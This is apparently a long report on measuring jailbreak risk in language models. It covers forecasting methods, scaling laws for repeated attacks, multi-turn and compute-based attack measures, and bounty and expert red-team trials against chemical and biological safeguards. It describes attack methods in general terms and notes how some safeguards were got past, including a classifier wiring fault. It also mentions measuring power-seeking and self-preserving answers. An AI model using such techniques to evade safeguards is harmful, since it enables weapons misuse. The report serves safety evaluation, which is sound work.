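To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions for making it. They then used evaluation sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

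| Quantity | Average log error, extreme-value method | Average log error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A log error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten, so errors of 1.7 and 2.4 are factors of about 50 and 250. The forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. But most of these misses involve tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. Larger evaluation sets improved the forecasts, and with 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten.

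The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives a developer a false sense of safety. The extreme-value method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the baseline did so in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the extreme-value method tends to overestimate the risk.

These experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model's word probabilities. A different sentence with the same content would serve a real attacker equally well. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted every answer that contained a key term. The average log error fell to 0.17, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.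 Counting key terms is also only a proxy for real help, because an answer can contain the right term and still be useless.

The method also worked for ordinary use. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. Developers most need forecasts for questions where no evaluation prompt made the bad answer more likely than not. On those questions, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline.

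All of these forecasts assume that attackers do not adapt and that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries, by at most three orders of magnitude. They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small beta test, and updating the forecast with new queries during deployment. This would work well for users whose behaviour changes slowly, but an attacker who uses each refusal to write a better prompt changes the query distribution with every attempt.

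### Estimating one query's risk with fewer samples

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for each test query, and small probabilities take many samples to measure. If the probability is one in 10,000, a tester who samples 500 answers will see nothing harmful 95% of the time. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it counts any answer that a judge model marks as harmful, rather than only one fixed sentence.

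It uses importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. The experimenters first make an unsafe version of the model by activation steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse. They sample answers from this unsafe version and then correct for the difference between the two models:

*estimate = average of [1 if harmful, otherwise 0] × [answer's probability under the original model ÷ its probability under the unsafe version]*

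Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and is 5,000 times as likely as the original model to give each of those answers. Then 500 samples from the unsafe version will include about 250 harmful answers, each counting as 1/5,000. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000.

If the steering is too strong, the unsafe version generates answers that the original model would almost never generate, and the estimate becomes erratic. The experimenters therefore blend the two models' word probabilities, or use the unsafe version for only the beginning of an answer and the original model for the remainder. They choose the settings using a tenth of the queries and apply them to the rest.

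For most queries, 1,000 samples from the unsafe version gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. But this comparison leaves out every query that produced nothing harmful in 10,000 samples, so it can't show how accurate the method is for the rarest failures. Some estimates are far too low to check by direct sampling. For one question about demeaning someone because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion.

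Because these estimates took less compute, the experimenters could also measure the effect of rewording. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries, without trying to get past any safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. Sending that paraphrase once is therefore about 20 times as likely to succeed as sending the original 10,000 times, which has less than a 1% chance of success. Direct sampling of the riskiest paraphrases produced harmful answers after fewer attempts, which supports the estimates at the high end of the range.

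The experimenters also used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to forecast the worst query among the rest, and the forecasts matched the results well. But a random split probably puts paraphrases of the same question in both groups, which makes the test easier than forecasting for new questions. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model. The experiments covered only single questions to small open models that do not reason before they answer.

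Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study still rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They estimate how often a random input makes a tiny language model, with one to four layers, choose one particular word. Methods that search for such inputs often find none and give an estimate of exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu instead break the event into a chain of less rare ones, just as six successive one-in-ten steps make up a one-in-a-million chance.

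Their method is more accurate on two of the three models if overestimates and underestimates count equally. When underestimates count for much more, an older method that tends to overestimate can score better, so Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risk might reasonably prefer it. Producing a single word from a tiny model is very different from producing a harmful answer, but an estimate of zero from a failed search is a problem at any scale. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts sampling methods from statistical physics to the same problem, and likewise warns that failures too rare to appear in testing will probably appear in deployment.

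### How success grows with retries

Because some harmful queries have much higher elicitation probabilities than others, repeated attempts succeed on the easy ones early, and progress then slows down.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this slowdown with a simple rule. They assume that the chance of success on one attempt follows a beta distribution across queries, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Each attempt uses a newly generated attack prompt as well as a new answer. After many attempts, the share of queries that have never succeeded is:

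*share unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n ÷ N)^α*

The exponent α comes from the results of the first *n* attempts, and a larger α means faster progress for the attacker. (One passage in the paper mistakenly reverses this relationship.) If 40% of queries are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% will still be unbroken after 1,000 attempts and 6% after 10,000. If all the queries were equally easy to break, only 0.01% would still be unbroken after 1,000 attempts.

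Feng and colleagues tested the rule with 159 harmful requests, three automated attacks, two target models and two judge models. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A baseline that uses each request's observed success rate had an average error of 12.04 points. It underestimates the success rate because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed.

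The most effective attack can depend on the number of attempts, so testing each attack only once can give the wrong ranking for an attacker who tries many times. One of the three attacks only changes letters and capitals at random. Against GPT-4.1 mini, it did worse on a single attempt than a model trained to write jailbreaks, but it had overtaken that model by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained model on 75%.

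The choice of judge can affect the estimated success rate more than forecasting error does. For the random-letters attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the measured success rate after 1,000 attempts was 98% with one judge and 88% with the other. Judging errors also accumulate with retries. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of queries that never produce a harmful answer will appear jailbroken after 10,000 attempts. The earlier finding that Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of queries in 10,000 samples therefore depends on a very accurate judge, and would be more convincing if human reviewers had checked the queries with only one or two flagged answers.

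With some attacks, progress stops slowing down. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose a more general rule for *k* attempts:

*share unbroken after k attempts ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)*

Here *C* is a constant and ν has the same role as α. The new term, μ, depends on the safest queries in the set. If some queries are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the rule is the same as before. If the attack gives even the safest query some minimum chance of failing, μ is above zero and the unbroken share eventually shrinks exponentially. Halder and colleagues found the slower pattern when there was no attack or a weak one. A strong attack produced the exponential pattern in the small Llama-3.2-3B, but a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, still showed the slower pattern under attack.

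A short test could easily miss the difference. If μ is 0.001, the exponential term reduces the unbroken share by only about 10% over the first 100 attempts, but by a factor of more than 20,000 over 10,000 attempts. A developer who fitted the slower rule to the first 100 attempts would badly underestimate what an attacker could do with 10,000 attempts.

An attack with a positive μ can succeed on every query in the set, so it has some of the breadth of a universal jailbreak, but it may lack the reliability and detail of one.

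### Risk over whole conversations

Most of these experiments test one query at a time, but an attacker can approach a forbidden topic over several turns. Wang and colleagues built a method called C3LLM to measure the risk of a whole conversation. They had language models write 100 related but milder queries for each of 28 chemical and biological scenarios and 40 cybercrime scenarios. They linked queries with similar meanings into a network and drew conversations from it at random.

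The conversations were drawn in four ways. The first picks queries independently and sometimes adds a known jailbreak in front. The second follows links in the network so that each query leads naturally to the next. The third does the same but ensures that the last query is close to the harmful goal. The fourth favours queries nearer the goal after the model answers and queries further away after it refuses.

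The results depend heavily on how the conversations are sampled. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on cybercrime, the typical 95% interval for the chance of a catastrophic answer was 9% to 31% with independent queries and 32% to 61% with adaptive ones, with 100 queries per scenario in both cases. For DeepSeek-R1, adaptive queries gave a lower interval (54% to 81%) than independent queries with occasional jailbreaks (72% to 94%). For Claude Sonnet 4 on chemical and biological scenarios, all four sampling methods gave the same interval, 0.1% to 10.6%.

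Testing the queries one at a time usually gave a lower success rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower end of the interval was more than five percentage points above the single-query success rate in 157 of the 160 cybercrime tests. Part of the gap arises because a conversation gives the model several chances to fail. Context explains some of the rest, since models sometimes refused a question on its own but answered it after a few related or harmless turns. Wang and colleagues also compared their intervals with fixed five-query conversations, and the lower end was more than five points higher in only 22 tests.

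Of the methods in these experiments, the adaptive one most closely resembles a person who learns from refusals. However, it uses a fixed rule to choose from a fixed set of queries, so it can find a good sequence of those queries but can't write new ones.

### Counting the attacker's computing

Counting attempts gives equal weight to a random change of capitals and an hour of automated optimisation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead measure the attacker's computation in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). They borrow the idea from cryptographers, who rate a cipher by the work needed to break it. Their main measure is the average computation per request at which an attack first succeeds on half of the requests.

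The experiments tested ten small open models against three kinds of attack, allowing at most ten queries per request. One attack uses the model's internal gradients to optimise a string of text, another has a second model rewrite the prompt after each answer, and the third, which needs the least computation, applies ready-made templates. In the Qwen2.5 family, going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters increased the computation needed for the gradient attack 20-fold, from 20 to 400 trillion operations. For the template attack, it increased only 2.8-fold, and the success rate within ten queries fell slightly, from 99% to 94%. An attacker would use the templates, so the working attack that needs the least computation is a better guide to a model's safety than the average over all attacks.

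Safety training had mixed effects. One safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B was slightly harder to break with templates than the standard version, but the gradient attack succeeded against it 67% of the time, up from 36% for the standard version. The effort needed to break the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between categories of harm, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least. A developer worried about one domain could not see this variation from a single average.

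Computing time is probably not what limits a skilled attacker, at least for models of this size. The gradient attack on 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. Even a twentyfold increase would deter few people. The attacker's time and skill are scarcer, and the measure leaves out both. It also leaves out the work of inventing the attack, which someone does once before others can copy the attack for free. Attack strings optimised on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to the larger Qwen3-8B without further optimisation.

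### Attacks outside the sampled distribution

Like the bound from a clean run, all of these estimates apply only to attacks from the source the tester chose, such as a prompt to a query-writing model or a set of templates. In the invented example, the forecast for the worst of a million queries was 5%. Someone might devise a new kind of prompt that works 90% of the time and the query-writing model would not have produced in a trillion attempts. The forecast would still be correct for the million queries, but it would not help predict what that person could do.

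Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which attackers designed their methods around 12 recent defences and got past them more than 90% of the time. The original tests had reported failure rates near zero, but they used fixed sets of attacks or weak optimisation. More samples from the same attacks would have made those estimates more precise, but still far too low for attackers who adapt to the defence.

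Testers can also search for a harmful output directly, by optimising a prompt or retraining the model. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find failures too rare to ever occur in use, and may miss others by searching in the wrong place. Even a successful search does not show how likely a person with two weeks and no access to the weights would be to find an attack.

Repeated sampling works best for harms where the relevant queries are already known. A developer with a good sample of recent traffic can estimate how many harmful answers a tenfold increase in use would bring. It can also work out how well a refusal protects against someone who just asks again, and decide how many retries to allow before it suspends an account. But a developer can measure the chance that someone will invent a universal jailbreak only by letting people try to invent one, because that chance depends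 on what people can think of when their first ideas fail.

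## Trials in which people search for universal jailbreaks

In 2022 the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research measured how often one system failed on ordinary inputs and how long people took to find a failure on purpose. Training the system against attacks doubled the search time but did not change the measured failure rate. Anthropic and AISI have since run similar trials on safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but in some of them people succeed so rarely that the results are much less precise.

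### Failure rate and search time on the same system

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to describe an injury to any character. A classifier scored each proposed sentence and discarded those that might describe one. The researchers set the classifier so strictly that it also discarded about a quarter of the harmless sentences.

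The researchers then trained the model on its own failures in three rounds. Contractors found the first set of failures by hand, another language model reworded those to make the second, and contractors found the third using an editing tool.

To measure the failure rate, contractors labelled 100,033 new story snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier and the fully trained one each missed two of these. That is 20 misses per million snippets, or 0.08% of the snippets with injuries, with a 95% interval from 0.01% to 0.3%. An interval that wide could easily hide an improvement. The researchers would have needed about 1.8 million labelled snippets per classifier for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 10 misses per million. Ziegler and colleagues call random sampling a very expensive way to measure systems this reliable.

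The search times were far more informative. With the editing tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes (95% interval 12 to 14) to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes (24 to 29) in the trained one. Without the tool, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. These estimates are precise because contractors found about 1,300 failures across four versions of the classifier. The comparison was also fair because each contractor attacked a randomly chosen version each day without knowing which one it was.

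At two misses in about 100,000 snippets, someone reading one random snippet every 15 seconds would need about 200 hours to find a failure. A contractor deliberately looking for one needed less than an hour, even without the tool. This is partly because the contractors could write the fourth sentence themselves, including sentences the story model would almost never produce.

Redwood Research soon took a less favourable view of the project. Its *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) reports that the work "fell well short" of its aim, a system with no failures that anyone could find. After the paper came out, a member of the team used the editing tool to find a blatant failure, a violent death, in about 40 minutes. The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, because they were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the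 text. Redwood also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise text made with the tool. If so, the doubled search time overstates how well the classifier would resist a different kind of attack.

### A bounty that found no universal jailbreak

Anthropic's first large trial tested a prototype of its safeguard classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues ran it with HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. About 800 people applied, 405 received invitations and 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers' block at least three times. Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and two months, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to all ten.

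The red teamers worked for an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and sent in 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine reports answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail of an unguarded model, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful person answered six across all their reports.

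The questions differed greatly in difficulty. More than 30 reports reached the half-detail mark on the easiest question, but only four did on the hardest. A trial with ten easier questions might well have produced a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious actor would need answered.

One reported jailbreak seemed to get answers to every question. The cause was a fault in how Anthropic had connected the classifier to the model, which let through up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this report. That makes sense in a test of the classifier, but less sense when estimating the per-attacker probability for a whole system, since an attacker can use a software fault as readily as a weakness in the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran into the same problem in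 later work and now treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement.

None of the 183 people succeeded, so the 95% upper bound on the per-attacker probability is 1.6%. Counting all 405 people invited would halve the bound, but more than 200 of them barely tried or never started. Even the 183 spent only about 26 hours each on average, roughly a third of the two working weeks that Clymer and colleagues take as the minimum for a serious misuse attempt.

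The prototype was also unusable as a product. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service because Anthropic had put robustness ahead of everything else, and a system that refuses that often should be hard to jailbreak.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a classifier-guarded model for a week. Participants had to pass eight levels in order, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's own account (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the task, over more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

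Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. It called a second method borderline, because the participant had to feed in parts of the answer to pass the last question and make large changes for some other questions. The remaining two got detailed answers to all eight questions but did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

| What counts as success | Successes | Share of 339 participants | 95% interval |
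|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak | 1 | 0.3% | 0.01% to 1.6% |
| Universal or borderline | 2 | 0.6% | 0.1% to 2.1% |
| Detailed answers to all eight questions, by any method | 4 | 1.2% | 0.3% to 3.0% |

The last row is probably the most relevant to misuse, since a weapon-maker isn't limited to one method. All three shares may be too high. Anthropic's chart shows that 339 people passed the first question, so the participant count seems to leave out everyone who failed it.

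The timing of the successes is evidence against a constant discovery rate. If people had worked equally long each day and succeeded at a constant rate, the chance of all four successes falling in the last two of the seven days would be under 1%. The levels came in a fixed order, which ruled out very early successes, and Anthropic announced cash prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 only on the third day. By the end of the week, people had probably also learned how the classifiers reacted.

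If the trial had stopped after five days, it would have recorded about 2,600 hours without a success. The hourly bound would then have put the discovery rate at no more than one per 880 hours. That rate implies at most 1.2 expected successes in the remaining 1,100 hours or so, but there were four. The bounty for the prototype lasted two months, which gave participants more time to learn, but they could stop at any time, and many may have given up before they had learned enough to succeed.

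Anthropic notes that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real weapon-maker would have to follow the instructions and see what happened. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness. The grader caused few errors. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and a rerun with better settings would have changed 0.26% of results.

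### Four systems compared by red-team queries

The next bounties used both queries and hours as units. Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems in turn. The "last-generation" system has one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The exchange classifier replaces both with a single model that reads each answer together with the request. The two-stage system saves money by having a small classifier screen every exchange and send only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the production-grade system, the first stage is a calculation on the guarded model's internal activations that takes very little compute.

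A high-risk vulnerability is again a method that answers more than five of the eight questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries (95% interval) | Methods that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32) | 1 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 21) | 0 |
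| Production-grade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 0 |

The numerator of each rate counts methods, not harmful outputs, so the rate is more like the number of discoveries per hour than the share of users' queries that get a harmful answer.

The production-grade system has the lowest rate, but one discovery is very little evidence. If that system were as easy to break as the last-generation system, and the 14 vulnerabilities in the two trials fell at random across all 893,000 queries, there would be a 15% chance of seeing at most one in the production-grade system's share of the queries. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 5%. It would have been about 5% if red teamers had found two vulnerabilities in twice as many queries, which is the same rate. If they had found none in the actual number of queries, it would have been 4%.

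The lack of universal jailbreaks is even weaker evidence. At the last generation's rate of four in 695,000 queries, red teamers would have found an average of 1.1 in 198,000 queries and would have found none about a third of the time.

The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all four systems were equally robust, a total that low would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer designs are better, but the trials differed in other ways. From the two-stage system onwards, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave red teamers the old questions and grading criteria to practise on. They also stopped charging queries against participants' credits. Free queries may lead people to send more per idea, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities per query even if the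 safeguards stayed the same. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, although Cunningham and colleagues think the classifier matters much more than the model behind it.

The denominator also needs adjusting. Some people joined the bounty to get free use of the model, so Cunningham and colleagues count only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. The 198,000 queries to the production-grade system took an estimated 1,736 hours, an average of one query every 32 seconds. That pace suggests some participants used scripts. Someone who automatically sends a thousand variations of one idea adds a thousand queries but perhaps no more insight than someone who sends ten.

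### Discovery times

The four universal jailbreaks of the last-generation system took an average of 27 hours each to find, by the finders' own estimates. The one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. These times are easy to misread because they include only people who succeeded. Suppose 100 people each search until they succeed or reach 50 hours, and four succeed after an average of 27 hours. The group has then worked about 4,900 hours, so people like these need about 1,200 hours of work per jailbreak on average, and an individual who plans to spend 27 hours has only a small chance of finding one.

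Cunningham and colleagues also report the shortest time anyone needed to find a high-risk vulnerability in each system. This time was longest for the production-grade system, at 30 hours, but that figure comes from a single discovery, while the figure for the last-generation system is the shortest of 13. The shortest time tends to be lower when there are more discoveries, even if the systems are equally hard to break, so they prefer the rate per query as their main measure.

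### What thousands of clean hours still allow

The table gives the 95% hourly bound, 3/*T*, for the two trials that ended without a universal jailbreak and for which Anthropic estimated the hours.

| Trial | Hours without a universal jailbreak | Highest chance for a 100-hour attacker | Highest chance for a 1,000-hour attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype bounty, low estimate | 3,242 | 9% | 60% |
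| Prototype bounty, central estimate | 4,720 | 6% | 47% |
| Prototype bounty, high estimate | 7,417 | 4% | 33% |
| Production-grade system | 1,736 | 16% | 82% |

These are upper bounds, and the true chances could be far lower. The last column also applies to ten separate attackers who spend 100 hours each, because together they work 1,000 hours. Even by the central estimate, the prototype bounty does not rule out a 47% chance that at least one of these attackers would succeed.

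If the report that exploited the software fault counts as a success, the prototype's bound for a 100-hour attacker rises from 6% to just under 10%. The same bound is 12% for the public demonstration, which had one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours.

The production-grade system has a weaker bound than the prototype mainly because its trial was shorter, which does not mean the system itself is weaker. Lowering its bound for a 100-hour attacker to the prototype's 6% would take about 3,000 more hours without a success. The production-grade system is also much more practical, because it refuses only about one production query in 2,000.

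All of these bounds apply only to people like those who took part. In the bounty for the two-stage system, red teamers sent 569,000 queries, and no method they found answered all eight questions. If they worked at the same pace as those who attacked the production-grade system, they spent about 5,000 hours, enough for a bound of about 6% for a 100-hour attacker. But experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system. The bound was not wrong about the bounty's participants, but a developer would have been badly mistaken to apply it to all attackers.

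### Expert timings from AISI

AISI's staff attack models professionally and have jailbroken every model they have tested, in minutes or hours rather than thousands of hours. The best-known comparison is between two models released six months apart. One took them 10 minutes to jailbreak, and the other took more than seven hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls it a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

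Davies explains that the team broke the first model with an attack that was already public. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the work of inventing the attack. The two times measure slightly different things, so they don't show that inventing a new attack became 40 times harder. Defeating known attacks is still real progress, because a novice is most likely to start with them.

Each of these times is also a single observation. If a team finds jailbreaks at a constant rate, one success after seven hours is compatible with an average of about 2 to nearly 280 hours. By the same reasoning, an observed ratio of 40 is compatible with a true ratio of about 1 to 1,600. The uncertainty is probably smaller than this, because AISI's experts have attacked many models and presumably know whether a result was lucky. Still, Redwood's contractors could establish an effect as small as a doubling because they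 had hundreds of successes to average.

Davies also reports times of about 30 minutes and about five hours for the latest models from different companies. He attributes the improvement to money and effort spent on particular safeguards, not to smarter models. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to break, and has to repeat the trial for each new model. Davies also says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated methods, so a time measured one year may overstate how long a jailbreak would take the next.

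In a newer test, which covered cyberattacks instead of biology, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying how effective the final version was. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to a version OpenAI has since replaced, and there is no equivalent figure for the version people use.

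AISI has also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to attack biological safeguards. It reports dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. This confirms that skilled people can break these systems, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many hours or attempts it took.

The bounties imply a much lower discovery rate than AISI's times do. The central estimate for the prototype bounty implies at most one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours, and the production-grade trial implies at most one per 580 hours. AISI's times suggest a rate closer to one per six or seven hours for the models it tested. The models, questions and definitions differ, so the ratio between these rates does not measure skill, but a factor of around 100 or more is hard to explain by those differences alone.

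### How reliable the hours are

The 4,720 hours are an estimate, since nobody observed the red teamers at work. Sharma and colleagues divided time into equal intervals and counted a person as working during every interval in which they sent at least one query. They chose the interval length whose estimates best matched the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. Each respondent received $50, regardless of the number of hours they reported.

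The interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours allows for errors in this method, but not for participants generally exaggerating their hours. If everyone claimed twice the hours they worked, the true total would be about 2,360 hours, and the bound for a 100-hour attacker would be 12% instead of 6%.

Scripts could instead inflate the total, because time when a program was sending queries would count as time a person spent working. When Sharma and colleagues removed queries sent much faster than anyone could type them, the estimate changed by less than 150 hours.

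Cunningham and colleagues counted the 1,736 hours in fixed five-minute intervals, so someone who sends a query, thinks for half an hour and sends another is credited with ten minutes. The method may therefore miss much of the planning behind a difficult attack. If it does, the real effort was greater and the bound should be lower. The two trials did not measure time in exactly the same way, so the difference between 4,720 and 1,736 hours may be partly an artefact.

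Measuring attacks in money avoids some of these problems, because a tester can record what each attempt costs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm and colleagues tested four models with a fixed set of attacks. They report no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for the two most resistant models, but this result covers only the attacks in that set.

### Rewards and pass marks

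Anthropic paid $95,000 in the prototype bounty, or about $20 per estimated hour, and $55,000 in the public demonstration, or about $15 per hour. Most participants earned nothing, while the successful ones earned far more than the average. A skilled security specialist could probably earn more elsewhere with less risk of going unpaid, so the strongest potential attackers may not have taken part.

Red teamers also adjust their work to what they are paid for. In the prototype bounty, an answer earned its reward once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so red teamers had no reason to improve it further. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced more powerful attacks. The later bounties added 5% to the reward for each answer with at least 75% of the detail, and moved money from partial successes to universal ones. Instructions had a similar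 effect on Redwood's contractors, leading them to focus on borderline injuries.

Simon Willison, a software developer and widely read blogger, also criticized the pass mark. He was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, and argued that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Results from the prototype bounty give his argument some support. If the pass mark had been seven questions out of ten, nine reports would have succeeded instead of none, a rate of one per 520 hours. At that rate, an attacker working for 100 hours would have had about a 17% chance of success.

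Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that many of those answers were less useful than their scores suggest. The automatic grader checks an answer for points that an unguarded model would normally include. When people read the high-scoring answers, they found that many had the right terms but lacked the context needed to carry out the task. Red teamers had exploited the grader more often than they had defeated the classifiers. This is a good reason to discount the nine reports, but it also weakens the case for using the same grader to compare systems.

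A simple model by Sharma and colleagues gives another reason to require answers to all the questions. It assumes that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful red teamer. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of 20 steps is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%. The model treats the steps as independent and equally hard, which Sharma and colleagues call a simplification. A real attacker could also spend extra time on the steps where the AI refused, or look for those answers elsewhere. Partial jailbreaks are probably much less useful than universal ones, but not by the many orders of magnitude that this calculation implies.

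### How far red teamers resemble real attackers

Most participants in the prototype bounty had jailbroken language models before, and some hunted for security flaws full time. Anthropic used another of its models, Claude 3 Opus, to score applicants on effort, skill and ethics, and invited the highest scorers. The group was therefore more skilled at jailbreaking than the novice Clymer and colleagues have in mind. Selecting for ethics is sensible when participants will be attacking weapons safeguards, but it excludes people inclined to use stolen accounts or buy methods from criminals.

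The trials gave red teamers several advantages that a real attacker, such as a novice with no scientific training, would not have. They received the questions, so they did not have to work out what a weapons project would need to know. Anthropic described the structure of the safeguards to them. After first submitting a report, they learned which answers had passed and usually had one more try.

Other differences make the trials understate the risk. A determined group could work for many months, whereas the average participant in the prototype bounty spent 26 hours. The group could also divide the work among specialists, build its own software or wait for someone else to publish a method.

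The bounties therefore probably overstate the danger from a lone novice who has to find a jailbreak unaided. AISI's timings, which are measured in hours, are the better guide to the danger from an organised group with skilled engineers. Most developers have to consider both kinds of attacker, because novices can copy the jailbreaks that experts find.

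## Models of bioweapons misuse and the choice of measure

Suppose 20 people a year try to make a biological weapon with an AI model's help. In the invented case worked out below, publishing one universal jailbreak raises the expected number of successes from 0.05 a year to 0.12. On a service that receives a billion queries a day, those 20 people's questions would change the per-query rate by less than 0.01 per million. The per-query rate counts every harmful answer equally, but in a weapons project the value of an answer depends on which other answers the same person already has.

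### Why one answer is worth little to a novice

One failed step can stop a long technical project. Novices get stuck at many steps and often can't predict which ones, because each question depends on how the last step went. If an assistant leaks one answer in a thousand, it will rarely leak the one a particular novice needs at that point.

Novices also can't tell good answers from bad ones. If a novice relies on the model for 20 steps of a project, and each answer has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 12%. An expert who recognises a wrong answer can ask again, but a novice may not find out until a step fails weeks later, and may still not know which answer caused the failure. Clymer and colleagues consider heavily penalising wrong submissions in their red-team test, because a real novice would lose time by acting on them. They choose to leave out the penalty,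 which is the more cautious option because it makes evasion look quicker than it would be for a novice.

The choice between the two measures depends on the shape of *h(k)*, the harm that one person can do with *k* harmful answers. If *h* is a straight line through zero, total harm depends only on the total number of answers, and the per-query rate is enough. If *h* stays near zero until *k* is large, total harm also depends on how many answers each person gets, as it did with the two hypothetical assistants. The argument for the per-attacker measure is that *h* has the second shape for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon.

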